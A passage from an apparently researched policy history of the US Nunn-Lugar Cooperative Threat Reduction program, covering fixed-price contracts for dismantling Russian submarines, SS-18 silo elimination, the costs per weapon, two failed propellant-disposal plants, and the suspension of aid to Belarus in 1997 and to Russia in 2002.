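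The rocket forces had some advantages over the navy. Missiles have no reactors, and Russia already had six sites for eliminating them. The navy had almost nowhere to put radioactive waste and spent fuel. Even so, the contrast suggests that supplying tools is enough only if the recipient already has a working industry and can pay the people who use them.

### Why the Pentagon began paying by the submarine

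In August 1996 the directors of the three yards met Roland Lajoie, the retired general in charge of CTR. They said they were trying to turn their yards into businesses and needed work. Lajoie's team described the integrating-contractor arrangement the program had adopted in Ukraine. The directors disliked the idea because they thought they could manage the work themselves.

At Zvezdochka in October, Perry told CTR's managers to find a better way of working with the yards. During the talks that followed, Russia's finance minister said the budget had no money for dismantling the submarines, missiles and bombers covered by START I. In late 1997 Reid and Thomas Kuenning, Lajoie's successor, recommended contracting directly with each yard at a fixed price per submarine. Perry's successor, William Cohen, agreed. Edward Baal, a production manager at Zvezdochka, recalled that "we honestly didn't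 expect such a proposal."

The new fixed-price contracts suited the Pentagon for three reasons. They did not require constant American supervision, which the yards could hardly allow because they were also building new warships for the Russian navy. They also avoided the expense of an integrating contractor, which CTR officials estimated at about $2 million per submarine, or $62 million for the 31 submarines then planned. Finally, the United States would not have to pay until it was satisfied with a yard's finished work, so the yard would bear most of the cost of any delay.

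CTR's managers still worried about failure and the criticism it would bring in Congress. The directors had spent their careers in a state-run economy and had never worked under a commercial contract.

| Signed | Shipyard | Submarines | Contract price | Average per submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | Zvezdochka | One Delta, already partly dismantled | $4,254,241 | $4.3 million |
| May 1998 | Nerpa | Two Deltas | $12,157,501 | $6.1 million |
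| June 1998 | Zvezdochka | Two Deltas | $12,594,081 | $6.3 million |
| January 1999 | Zvezda | One Delta and one Yankee | $11,489,630 | $5.7 million |

With each of the 1998 contracts, the United States still offered the shipyard between $0.8 million and $1.3 million worth of equipment, such as lighting towers and defueling gear, but it was now also paying for the work that the equipment supported. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) describes the same change across the whole program, from buying cranes, cutting tools and vehicles in 1992 to hiring contractors for most of the work.

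Before 1998 the yards had planned to dismantle one submarine every 16 to 18 months, but afterward they finished one every six to nine months. By the end of fiscal year 2001 the Pentagon had contracted for 20 submarines, and the work employed roughly 2,500 people at the three original yards. The improved equipment and the steady wages came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the faster pace. But the United States provided both, and Harahan has no doubt that the American contracts sped up the work.

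### The ruble collapse

When the ruble collapsed in August 1998, the Russian government defaulted on its bonds, devalued the currency and slashed its budget. The crisis made Russia ask for more help, but it did not cause the change of method, because the first shipyard contracts were already in force.

In 1997 Russia's defense ministry asked the United States to help eliminate 51 SS-N-20s, a solid-fuel submarine missile. In 1999 it asked for help with another 40. The following year Russia proposed expanding the submarine program from 31 submarines and 452 missiles to 42 submarines and 612 missiles.

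The United States was also willing to pay for more. After the crash, the Clinton administration shifted from direct financial aid to Russia to security projects. In January 1999 President Clinton asked Congress for $4.5 billion over five years for all U.S. agencies' nonproliferation work in the former Soviet Union, an increase of about 60 percent.

But some of CTR's growth predates the crisis. In 1997 the Pentagon raised its planned five-year budget for eliminating strategic arms in Russia from $365 million to $964 million. Clinton offered the extra help partly to encourage the Russian parliament to ratify START II, a 1993 treaty with deeper cuts. Two years later the parliament had still not ratified it, but the eliminations went ahead.

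The crisis also made regional governments resent the program's tax exemption more, because their own finances had collapsed and they could not tax the millions of dollars reaching the shipyards. When the umbrella agreement came up for renewal in 1999, Russia refused to extend it unchanged. In May Kuenning gave every contractor 30 days' notice that work would stop on June 16.

Three Russian ministries, supported by the shipyard directors, argued for keeping the program. The two ambassadors signed a provisional extension on June 15 and 16, just in time. The contracts had evidently built support for the program inside Russia, where workers would have lost their pay if it had ended.

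### One submarine, from retirement to scrap

A contract began when the navy and the defense ministry notified a shipyard that they had retired a missile submarine. The yard's director sent a proposal to the Pentagon, where specialists estimated the cost themselves. They then traveled to the yard to negotiate the price and milestones. The Pentagon verified the work in stages before paying for it.

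For a typical Delta-class submarine, the work went as follows:

1. **Warheads.** Technicians from the navy and the atomic energy ministry removed the warheads before the submarine reached the yard. This was outside the American contract, and no payment depended on it.
2. **Missiles.** Russian firms hired by the yard lifted the missiles onto the dock with American cranes. Other Russian enterprises drained and neutralized them at plants that the United States had paid to refurbish. CTR paid for this under separate contracts.
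3. **Display and cutting.** Workers left the empty missiles in the open for 90 days, as START I required, so that American satellites could observe them. A machine then shredded the missiles, and workers baled the metal for sale.
4. **Reactor fuel.** The yard hired navy service ships to unload the fuel from the submarine's two reactors. Emptying the reactors was part of the work covered by the fixed price, but CTR paid separately for handling much of the fuel afterward.
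5. **Launchers and hull.** Yard workers cut out the missile launchers and removed the reactor compartment for storage. They then cut up the rest of the hull and pressed the metal into blocks for sale. The yard collected its money as American officials accepted the milestones.

Spent reactor fuel soon became the main obstacle. Ron Alberto, the American officer managing the project, called it a "nemesis". The fuel had to travel thousands of kilometers by rail to the Mayak plant in the Urals, and Russia had only 18 of the special containers needed to carry it. As the shipyards dismantled submarines faster, spent fuel accumulated more quickly than the railway could remove it.

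The United States therefore had to pay for handling the submarines' fuel as well as for dismantling the submarines. It replaced worn equipment on the Russian navy's service ships, agreed to build onshore unloading facilities at two shipyards, and paid Mayak to reprocess the fuel from up to 15 submarines. In November 2001 it ordered the first 25 casks for storing and moving more fuel. CTR officials put the five-year cost of these fuel projects at $86.3 million.

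None of the yards could treat the water they used to wash contaminated clothing and equipment, and the excess went into the sea. CTR paid for treatment systems at two yards, one under a $16 million contract. Countries near the shipyards had their own reasons to help. Norway bought four railcars for spent fuel, and Japan provided a $29 million floating plant to treat radioactive water in the Far East.

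### One silo for an SS-18 missile

In the late 1990s Russia planned to eliminate 154 of its SS-18s by the end of 2007. The United States agreed to pay for destroying the missiles, the silos and 16 underground launch control centers, and used an American integrating contractor for the work.

Congress favored that arrangement, and Reid said the project needed more scheduling and oversight than his office could provide directly. Russian analysts complained about the expense of keeping American managers at remote missile bases. The shipyard estimates partly support their complaint, because a $2 million management charge would have added about a third to the price of a $6 million submarine contract.

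Russia's General Staff and the rocket forces chose which regiments to retire, and when. Technicians from the atomic energy ministry removed the warheads at the silo. As with the submarines, American contractors took no part in this.

Crews then drained the missile's toxic fuel into tanker trucks, which took it to the missile division's storage site. From there it had to travel by rail, and CTR bought 125 flatcars and 670 tank containers for the purpose. (Some of the fuel was supposed to go to a new disposal plant that never operated.)

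The empty missile went to a plant at Surovatikha, where the American company Brown and Root had a contract from August 2000 to renovate the site and manage the work. The plant cleaned out the remaining fuel and destroyed the missile's shell. The United States was also paying to destroy the 104 SS-18s returned from Kazakhstan there, having already paid to destroy their silos in Kazakhstan.

At the base, Russian subcontractors blew up the silo, which was made of concrete and reinforced steel. Harahan names Bechtel as the integrating contractor in his narrative, but a table in his book lists Brown and Root. On one project, which covered a division with seven regiments of SS-18s, the subcontractor was Rosobshchemash. It had been destroying missiles for the Russian government since the early 1990s, and the United States was now paying for its work.

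The Pentagon paid the American contractor, which paid the Russian firms. The work on each silo had to meet both the contract's terms and START I's elimination rules. In practice, the senior Russian manager on site set the schedule and, to some degree, the standard for when a silo was finished. American managers had to approve any change to the contract. The Pentagon relied on its contractor's staff and visits by its own officials to confirm the work. It therefore had less direct control over the result than at the shipyards, where it agreed milestones directly with the yard and checked each one before paying.

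### Audits and treaty inspections

American officials also visited Russian sites for audits under the umbrella agreement and inspections under START I. The audits checked whether Russia was using American equipment and services as agreed. By the end of 2001 the Pentagon had completed 112 audits and examinations across the recipient countries. After each one, the team sent a report to senior defense officials and congressional committees.

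Under START I, inspectors checked whether weapons had been destroyed. The inspections applied to every elimination the treaty covered, including when Russia destroyed missiles with its own money. Harahan writes that inspectors on the ground verified all the reductions.

These checks were independent of each other. An auditor would have had no complaint about a shipyard that kept its American crane in good order and used it only for dismantling, even if the yard never finished dismantling a submarine. An inspector could confirm that a silo had been destroyed without knowing who had paid for the explosives.

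CTR's project managers decided whether a contractor had earned its money. They traveled in small teams with engineers, interpreters and purchasing specialists, and in 2001 they made 169 visits to sites in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Harahan, who was a historian at the agency that employed the managers, considers these visits far more important than the audits. His job may have influenced his view, but the managers did see the work more often than the auditors and could reject it before the Pentagon paid.

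GAO found in 2005 that the Pentagon did not review projects after completing them, so it had no formal way to learn whether a finished project had been efficient or had achieved its purpose. The Pentagon agreed to start conducting these reviews.

### What the program destroyed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which has run CTR since 1998, kept a scorecard of the weapons the program had helped eliminate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reproduces the final version, from May 2013. An earlier version appears in the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, which probably dates from around January 2010, when a speech it mentions was given.

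| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by about 2010 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,473 | 774 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers | 442 | 156 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine missiles | 936 | 651 | 695 | 748 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 728 | 476 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 32 | 33 | 40 |
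| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear missiles carried by aircraft | 906 | 906 | 906 | 906 |

The scorecard combines all the recipient countries, but only Russia had missile submarines, so all the submarines were eliminated there. Ukraine and Kazakhstan account for 280 of the 498 silos, which leaves at most 218 in Russia. Russia's total may be closer to 190, because Kazakhstan also destroyed 27 test and training silos that the scorecard may include.

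Nunn and Lugar cite a total of more than 2,500 missiles. The figures in the table add up to that only if they include the 906 missiles carried by aircraft, which START I did not count as separate delivery vehicles. Without them, the total is 1,621.

By 2013 the program had reached only 55 percent of its target for mobile launchers, the lowest share of any weapon in the table. Most of these launchers carried the SS-25, a fairly modern missile. Russia asked for help eliminating its SS-25s in 1997, but its commanders tied the pace to the arrival of a newer missile, the SS-27, and would keep the old missiles longer if the new ones came late. The first SS-25 regiment was not gone until 2003. American funding for destroying the launchers could not make Russia retire them before it had replacements.

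The five parties to START I declared in December 2001 that they had met its final limits. In January 1998, before the first shipyard contract, the former Soviet states had 1,594 delivery vehicles, just below the limit of 1,600. But they still had 7,612 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, against a limit of 6,000. The shipyard contracts therefore mattered for START I compliance mainly because of the warhead limit.

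### What each weapon cost

Congress provided $2,404.6 million for strategic arms elimination in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Congressional Research Service credits CTR with helping to eliminate 768 land-based missiles, 651 submarine missiles and 155 bombers. Dividing one by the other gives a crude average:

$2,404.6 million ÷ (768 + 651 + 155) = $2,404.6 million ÷ 1,574 ≈ $1.5 million per weapon

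This average is misleading, mainly because the money also paid for destroying silos, launchers and submarines and for building or renovating plants. Adding the silos, mobile launchers, submarine launchers and submarines from the scorecard of about 2010 to the count lowers the average to roughly $880,000 per item. But that figure is not much more useful, because it counts a submarine and a single launch tube as one item each.

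The dates do not match either, since the funding runs to 2012 and the weapon counts date from about two years earlier. With the May 2013 counts of missiles and bombers, the average is about $1.35 million. The $2,404.6 million is also what Congress appropriated, not necessarily what the Pentagon spent. Nearly $200 million of CTR's money went to two disposal projects that never eliminated anything. The recipient also paid part of the cost of eliminating some weapons on the scorecard, since the program counted those it had helped to eliminate.

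The average also hides large differences between countries. Funding comes to about $3.4 million per silo in Ukraine, which had 176 silos, and about $0.6 million per silo in Kazakhstan. Ukraine's funding also covered bombers, a missile processing plant and years of storage for rocket motors. Kazakhstan sent its missiles to Russia, so the cost of destroying them is counted in Russia's total.

Contract prices are a better guide to the cost of a particular job. The four shipyard contracts in the table above came to $40.5 million for seven submarines, or about $5.8 million each. The 31 submarines in the original plan had 452 launchers, or almost 15 each, and at that average the contracts cost roughly $400,000 per launcher.

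That price excludes much of the missile and spent-fuel work. By 2001 the program expected to eliminate 41 submarines and 612 missiles, and its managers estimated the five-year cost at $385 million. If that estimate covered all 41 submarines, the full cost was about $9.4 million each, roughly 60 percent more than the average price in the first contracts.

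## Two disposal plants that were paid for and never used

At the shipyards, the Pentagon paid for finished work. In two other Russian projects, it paid for disposal plants in advance and trusted Russia to provide missile fuel for one and land for the other. Russia provided neither, and the Pentagon lost almost $200 million.

### A plant for converting heptyl

Crews drained a toxic fuel called heptyl from missiles such as the SS-18. Heptyl burns with the help of a second liquid, the oxidizer. In 1993 Russia asked for American help disposing of the heptyl. The request covered 30,000 metric tons of heptyl and 123,000 metric tons of oxidizer, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002). Pentagon officials later told GAO that Russia had described its storage tanks as full.

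Under the August 1993 agreement on eliminating delivery vehicles, the Pentagon was to supply eight transportable incinerators and 220 tanker railcars, and Russia was to burn the heptyl. In the spring of 1994 American officials proposed instead to invite companies to bid for disposing of it "in an environmentally sound manner", and Russia agreed to accept whichever method was most cost-effective.

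In April 1995 Thiokol Corporation won the contract to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would convert the heptyl into industrial solvent. Russia had agreed to pay for some of the equipment and infrastructure, but the Pentagon later added these to Thiokol's contract. In June 1999 the Pentagon hired Bechtel to design a system for turning the oxidizer into nitric acid.

By January 2002 the heptyl plant was almost ready for testing. According to Russia, it should have started working by the end of 1997.

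### Where the fuel went

That same month, officials of the Russian Aviation and Space Agency, which represented Russia in the project, let slip in informal talks that there might be no heptyl to convert. On February 13 the American director of CTR called the head of the agency's missile technologies division, who confirmed it. Russia had used the fuel for missile tests and for the Proton, a rocket that launched commercial satellites, and the storage tanks were almost empty.

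A Proton launch uses more than 170 tons of heptyl. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General counted 102 launches of heptyl-fueled rockets between 1995 and June 2002, which burned about 12,500 tons. It thought engine tests might have raised the total to more than 25,000 tons, because Russian officials said they tested every engine with a full load of fuel. An American space official told the auditors that acceptance tests do not always run that long, so the lower figure is safer to use.

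Russia's official explanation, sent in May 2002, was that by the mid-1990s its tanks were full, it had stopped making new heptyl, and it was launching very few Protons. It said that when launches began to increase in 1996, officials decided to reprocess old missile fuel for them. The auditors' launch data support only part of this account. Russia launched 13 Protons in 1994 but no more than nine in any year from 1995 to 1999. The end of new production probably mattered more, because after that even a steady launch program had to use missile fuel.

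The letter also attributed Russia's silence to a changing situation, which made it "very difficult for Russia to inform you properly" without harming its plans for eliminating missiles under START. But the space agency's project manager told the auditors that the Ministry of Defense owned the heptyl and had been selling it for space launches, and that he learned of the sales only in December 2001. Meanwhile, the ministry's fuel directorate kept asking him when the plant would be finished, which made him think it was still needed. He assigned the ministry 75 percent of the blame and his own agency 25 percent.

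The auditors never asked the ministry for its side, so it is hard to tell whether the ministry was hiding the sales or had another reason to want the plant. It may have wanted a free backup in case demand for the fuel fell. The head of the missile technologies division said the ministry still saw a need for the plant because nobody knew how many launches there would be.

Russian officials had told the Pentagon in December 1992 that they planned to use about 3,000 tons of the missile heptyl for space launches. Russian rockets burned more than 1,800 tons that year, so the estimate covered less than two years of launches. In September 1993, while it was planning the plant to dispose of the heptyl, the United States signed an agreement that helped create a market for it by letting Russia compete for commercial launch contracts.

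Pentagon officials remembered the early talks differently, and told GAO that Russia had said the heptyl could not be used for commercial launches. Russian officials may have given different answers at different times. Even so, the 1992 warning gave the Pentagon good reason to check how much fuel was left, both before it built the plant and during the lengthy construction.

### What the $164.5 million paid for

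By July 2002 the Pentagon had obligated $164.5 million to dispose of Russia's liquid propellant. Steensma (2003), a senior Pentagon auditor, broke the sum down for the House Armed Services Committee in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*. The table also gives the amounts paid out, from the 2002 audit.

| Purpose | Obligated | Paid out by July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
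| Heptyl plant, with shipping and logistical support | $94.4 million | $85.4 million |
| Railcars, tank containers, cranes, transport and preparations for running the plant | $51.1 million | $41.7 million |
| Oxidizer system | $17.8 million | $10.1 million |
| Upkeep and security of the idle heptyl plant | $1.2 million | Not listed |
| Total | $164.5 million | $137.2 million |

The auditors counted only $95.5 million of this as lost. That was the total paid for the heptyl plant and for the oxidizer system, which was still being designed when the Pentagon canceled it in July 2002.

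The auditors left out the railcars and containers, which crews had used to take fuel away from missiles that Russia was eliminating. That seems fair, but after the United States paid to drain the missiles and haul the heptyl to the Ministry of Defense's tanks, the ministry sold it. The auditors recommended asking Russia to spend the proceeds on CTR work. In August 2002 the Pentagon obtained only the right to audit them.

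The idle plant cost more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain. Russia said it could still provide about 12,000 tons of heptyl in the future, but that using it to test Proton rockets made better financial sense. In February 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved dismantling the plant and salvaging what could be saved. The Pentagon valued the equipment it was removing at about $1.5 million.

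### A plant without a site

The second plant was for the solid-fuel SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20 missiles. In April 1997 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to design, build and test it at Perm, near the Urals. Workers would burn the propellant in a closed system instead of in the open air, then deal with the by-products. The plant was to dispose of 17,494 metric tons of propellant and 916 motor cases by December 2002.

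According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003), the Pentagon knew before signing that it might not get permission to build. In January 1997 its technical panel warned that a Russian environmental permit could take much longer and cost more than Lockheed Martin expected. Similar permits in the United States could take many years, and the panel called applicants' record of getting them "rather dismal". On April 14 a senior official in Russia's Ministry of Defense wrote that people in Perm would block the plant and that Moscow probably could not overrule them. He mentioned a chemical weapons plant that local opposition had stopped.

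He was proved right within eight months. Perm rejected the plant in December 1997 after a local vote. The Russian prime minister moved the project to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, a Russian region with its own government. The Pentagon accepted the new site in February 1998.

The project had the same problem at Votkinsk. Russian agencies had to approve a feasibility study before the region would allocate land. A Russian institute finished the study in May 1999, but the agencies took until July 2001 to approve it. Residents protested, and the Udmurt government put off its decision until after local elections in April 2002. In July 2002 the space agency promised the land by the end of September, but in October it suggested ending the project.

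American officials refused to look for a third site because of the cost and delay. When they visited in December 2002, Udmurt officials told them that more than 80 percent of the population opposed the plant. District officials said it would be "political suicide" to ask Moscow to impose it. In January 2003, Russia formally recommended ending the project. The head of the space agency's missile technologies division asked the Americans not to compare the case with the heptyl plant.

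He had a point, since nobody had sold the solid propellant. Russia still had the motors and had to destroy them. The space agency also doubted that the plant would work as planned, and said that it could start destroying motors in 2007 at the earliest.

Most of the money went out while Russia was still deciding:

- $17.5 million by the time the feasibility study was finished in May 1999;
- $55 million over the next two years or so, while Russian agencies reviewed the study;
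- $27.2 million after they approved it, although there was still no land.

The total was $99.7 million, nearly twice the original price of the whole plant. The money paid for a design and some infrastructure, including a warehouse, an administrative building, two wells, a gas pipeline and four kilometers of gravel road. The auditors calculated that the Pentagon could have saved $82.2 million if it had paused after the feasibility study until it had the land.

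They also tried to find out what the Pentagon had done about the land in the early years. The previous project manager had kept his files on a laptop, and someone had since erased them. The Pentagon could not show that it had ever asked Russia to provide the site. Its project plans did not list land as a risk until April 2002, five years after the contract.

### How the two losses add up

When GAO wrote in 2005 that the two failures had cost almost $200 million, it was rounding figures that appear side by side in the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003):

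$95.5 million + $99.7 million = $195.2 million

This sum excludes the $164.5 million because that figure includes the transport equipment and money that the Pentagon had committed but not yet spent. The $195.2 million leaves out some costs that followed from the failures, including the upkeep of the heptyl plant and the $44.9 million that the Pentagon expected to need for storing missiles and burning solid-fuel motors elsewhere in Russia.

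### Why the Pentagon did not see it coming

Both projects came under the August 1993 agreement, which required very little of Russia. Russia's main duty was to give the Pentagon specifications for the equipment and services it wanted. The agreement did not require Russia to deliver heptyl to Krasnoyarsk or provide land for the other plant, and there was no penalty if it did not. According to GAO, CTR officials had accepted in good faith that Russia would do its part and saw no need to put that in writing.

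Another problem was that the space agency and its predecessors signed for Russia, but the Ministry of Defense owned the heptyl and the Udmurt government controlled the land. Even a binding promise from the space agency might not have been enough in either case. The agency's own project manager told the auditors that the Pentagon should have had an agreement with the ministry.

The Pentagon could have discovered the heptyl sales much earlier by measuring what was in the tanks. But it had no right to do this, because audits under the umbrella agreement did not cover Russia's own fuel stocks. Officials in the Pentagon's policy office said they had never asked for the right to inventory them.

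Even the audits that the agreements allowed were weak. American teams checked the fuel containers in 1996, 1998 and 1999, mainly by comparing serial numbers with a list. They had neither the equipment nor the training to open the containers safely, so they relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. Rail records might have shown heptyl being shipped to launch sites, but the teams had no right to see them. The inspections stopped after June 1999 because the two governments had extended the umbrella agreement without agreeing on new inspection procedures.

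These weaknesses did the most damage at Krasnoyarsk because heptyl drained from a missile can still be used as rocket fuel, whereas a cut-up submarine is worth only its scrap. The Pentagon was offering to take the heptyl away for free, while the space program would pay for it. As soon as Russia stopped making new heptyl, the ministry had a reason to sell, and each year of delay at the plant gave it more time to do so. A payer faces the same risk with anything the recipient could sell elsewhere, including AI chips.

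Russia's excuse that the plant was late is therefore only partly convincing. In June 2002 the head of the missile technologies division told the auditors that the delay had little effect on the decision to use the heptyl for launches. A plant that opened in 1997 would have processed some of the fuel only if the ministry had been willing to give up the sales.

### What the Pentagon changed

The first reforms came a few months after the heptyl disclosure. In July 2002 American and Russian officials began meeting twice a year to review every project that relied on unwritten promises. The Pentagon began dividing large projects into phases and requiring approval of each phase before the next could start. For the Votkinsk plant, it hired Bechtel in August 2002 only to plan the construction, and would not order the building work until the land was available. As a result, this last contract cost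 just $1.1 million.

In 2003, the Pentagon also put one official in charge of deciding whether each project could move to its next phase. That year the two sides began setting out their responsibilities for each project in a joint plan, and either could halt work if the other failed to meet its commitments. The Pentagon, for example, stopped new construction at a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye from March to June 2004, until Russia dropped its demands for unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

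The posts in the Pentagon's acquisition office that oversaw the program's schedules and costs were vacant from 1998 until the Pentagon filled them in July 2003. The policy office tried to do the work during that time, although its director said the staff were not qualified.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2004, Congress barred the Pentagon from obligating more than 40 percent of a construction project's cost until it had the permits needed to start building. At the solid-fuel plant's original price, the limit would have been about $21 million. A Pentagon official had objected that such a cap would raise costs without reducing risk. Congress allowed an exception for projects that the Secretary of Defense considered to be in the national interest. The Secretary also had to certify every year that Russia would use each plant for its intended purpose.

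For the solid-fuel motors, the Pentagon moved closer to the shipyard model. It proposed paying Russia a fixed fee for each motor after Russia burned it, so the Pentagon would owe nothing if a local government refused a permit. In September 2003, Russia signed a commitment to destroy a set number of motors in 2004 and 2005. The draft had gone further, setting deadlines of 2008 for all the SS-24s on railcars and 2016 for all the SS-25s on road launchers.

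The Pentagon did not get penalties into the amended agreements. A senior official said that including them might not be beneficial "from a policy perspective". The United States wanted the missiles gone, so withholding help to punish Russia could have hurt the United States just as much. Phased spending may be more useful than penalties because it limits the loss even when the recipient breaks its word.

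GAO reviewed the reforms in 2005 and found improvement. Of the 30 American officials it interviewed, 24 said the new system had helped them carry out projects. Their approval is weak evidence because they ran the system, but GAO also found that reviews had become more detailed and consistent. It concluded that the Pentagon could reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of relying on a recipient government.

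### Were these two plants exceptions?

The $195.2 million in losses was just under 4 percent of the $5.1 billion Congress had appropriated for CTR by fiscal year 2003. Steensma, whose office had exposed the heptyl failure, told Congress that the program's annual reports showed "steady and consistent progress".

The heptyl failure also did little harm to disarmament. The plant was meant to keep full storage tanks from delaying the destruction of missiles, and the space launches emptied the tanks anyway. The solid-fuel failure caused delay as well as waste, because Russia still had to destroy the motors.

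The $195.2 million is a larger share, about 11 percent, of the money Congress provided for eliminating strategic arms in Russia up to 2012. At the average price of the first shipyard contracts, it would have paid to dismantle more than 30 submarines.

The auditors saw similar risks in two bigger projects. One was a store at Mayak for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, which cost the Pentagon about $335 million. It had room for 25,344 containers, but in 2003 Russia planned to store only 6,250. The uranium was going instead to the United States for reactor fuel under a separate deal. The other project was the plant at Shchuch'ye, on which the Pentagon had spent $203.9 million by July 2003. Russia had by then approved only 13 of its 38 design packages, and the regional governor could still take back the land.

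These were warnings of possible losses, and the Pentagon thought the governor was unlikely to act because the region was poor and needed the jobs. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General replied that officials had said the same about Votkinsk.

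## When the payments stopped: Belarus in 1997, Russia in 2002 and Russia from 2012

The Pentagon kept paying for other work in Russia while the two disposal plants were failing. But three times, payments stopped for most or all of the work in a country. The United States cut off Belarus in 1997 because of its human rights record, and blocked new spending in Russia for much of 2002 because of doubts about chemical and biological weapons. In 2012, Russia itself decided to end the arrangement.

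### Belarus: the human rights condition

Belarus had already given up its nuclear weapons when it lost its aid. The last warheads left for Russia in November 1996, and the 81 SS-25 missiles had gone too. Belarus still had 81 launch positions, a stock of liquid missile fuel and some polluted bases. The Pentagon wanted the bases restored partly so that no rocket force could use them again.

By June 1996 the Pentagon had set aside $29.8 million for destroying the launch pads and disposing of the fuel, according to Harahan, but the work had hardly begun. American managers had asked what the fuel was made of, but Belarusian officials did not know, and Russia's defense ministry refused to tell them, citing secrecy laws. (Harahan calls it SS-25 fuel, but the SS-25 burned solid fuel, so this liquid fuel was probably left over from older missiles.) Russian commanders also kept Belarusian and American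 officials out of the abandoned sites in 1994 and 1995. An American firm, Controlled Demolition, won the contract for the pads in March 1996, but the Belarusian defense ministry then denied it access for more than a year.

Belarus had asked the United States to redirect Nunn-Lugar funds to eliminating conventional weapons. Under the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, it had to eliminate 3,758 tanks, artillery pieces, armored vehicles and combat aircraft, at an estimated cost of $33 million. Washington refused. Harahan thinks this was probably because Russia and Ukraine had much larger quotas and would have asked for the same. The United States was therefore offering about $30 million to eliminate launch pads that Belarus could tolerate, but no money for the conventional weapons work, which would cost about as much and which Belarus was struggling to pay for.

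On March 21, 1997, State Department spokesman Nicholas Burns announced that the United States had cut off $40 million in Nunn-Lugar aid to Belarus. The country had failed the human rights condition, one of six for certification. The authorities had detained twenty protesters in Minsk the day before the announcement. Burns said Belarus had no political freedoms at all, according to the *Report on State Department Noon Briefing, March 21* (1997).

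The cut-off applied only to money the Pentagon had not yet obligated. Burns said the destruction of the launch pads could continue because the funds were already committed. Planned radiological surveys, rocket fuel disposal and elimination of other nuclear infrastructure could not go ahead. He said aid could resume later that year or in 1998 if Belarus's record improved enough for certification.

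The two governments then argued over who had stopped the work. In late June President Alexander Lukashenko accused the United States of breaking its promise to pay, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Criticizes Comments by Belarusan President on Nuclear Silos* (1997). One of his officials said that work at the missile sites had stopped for lack of money. John Dinger, another State Department spokesman, replied that the American contractor had been ready for a year but could not get in.

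The dates support Dinger, since Belarus was keeping the contractor out long before the March announcement. But the American position was not entirely consistent either. Burns had said work on the pads could go ahead, while Dinger said in July that money for them could be made available if Belarus improved its human rights record, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1997).

The Congressional Research Service lists only $3.3 million for eliminating strategic arms in Belarus, about a ninth of what the Pentagon had planned. It also describes the effort there as complete, but only the removal of the missiles and warheads was. *Belarus Overview*, a country profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, reports that dismantling of the 81 launch positions stopped in 1997. It puts the fuel at more than 1,000 tons and the oxidizer at more than 7,000 tonnes.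 Harahan includes a Pentagon photograph of a launch site being destroyed, so crews may have demolished some of the pads before the work ended.

There is no sign that the cut-off improved human rights in Belarus. The Congressional Research Service lists no later funding for eliminating strategic arms there, and Harahan writes that the whole program collapsed as relations broke down. Lukashenko had signed a union treaty with Russia in April 1996, almost a year before the announcement, and his government was already hostile to Western projects, which the loss of $40 million was unlikely to change.

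The United States risked little by enforcing the condition, because the warheads were already in Russia. If Belarus had failed the human rights test in 1994, the United States would have had to weigh enforcing it against removing 81 nuclear missiles. It faced a more similar choice with Russia in 2002.

### Russia in 2002: one certificate for every project

The law required one certification a year for Russia as a whole. One of the six conditions was a commitment to comply with all relevant arms control agreements, so doubts about a biological laboratory could block a contract to cut up a submarine. The law gave the president no way to waive the conditions for CTR.

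The Clinton administration delivered its last certification on January 20, 2001, the day it left office. The Bush administration did not issue the next one, due a year later. Bleek (2002), in *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*, reported the reasons officials gave. They complained that Russia allowed little access to its military biological facilities and still employed veterans of the old offensive program in important defense posts. They also worried that Russia could still make biological agents. On chemical weapons, they doubted that the 40,000 metric tons Russia had declared was its whole stockpile, and they found its plan for destroying the stockpile inadequate.

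Clinton's officials had similar concerns but certified Russia anyway. Elisa Harris, who had worked on nonproliferation at Clinton's National Security Council, said all the relevant agencies had judged the Russian government to be committed to its obligations. According to the Congressional Research Service, they based this judgment on verbal assurances from President Yeltsin, and Bush had the same information when he withheld certification. Russia therefore lost its certification mainly because a new president interpreted "committed" more strictly.

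Harahan gives a somewhat different explanation, connecting the refusal to the disputes over the fuel plants, the plutonium store at Mayak and the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye. Those disputes may have hardened attitudes in Washington, since the heptyl disclosure came about a month before the administration notified Congress. But the National Security Council gave chemical and biological weapons as the reason, and the law contained no condition about wasted money.

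The Pentagon could keep spending money it had already obligated, but it could not commit any more. In the spring of 2002 a State Department official said that relatively few projects had suffered, but that the number was "increasing daily as current contracts expire". Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear fleet, reported that nearly a third of the Pentagon's activities in Russia shut down. The Carnegie Endowment (2002), a Washington research institute, reported that the affected programs included those dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers. Energy Department programs to secure nuclear material continued because the condition did not apply to them.

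The freeze mostly delayed the next round of contracts, and much destruction continued under existing ones. Harahan's figures for the year include three submarines, 98 submarine missiles and 12 SS-18 silos. The program obligated $342.2 million for fiscal year 2002, about 85 percent of what Congress had authorized.

Officials told the Carnegie Endowment that the freeze was temporary and meant to send Russia "a message". Yet the administration asked Congress on March 21 for the power to waive the conditions, before it had told Moscow that it would not certify. Congress agreed in the summer, and Bush signed the waiver on August 7. The White House's *Presidential Determination on Waiver of Restrictions on Assistance to Russia* (2002) shows that he did not certify Russia's compliance, as Harahan's account suggests, but only the case for waiving the restrictions.

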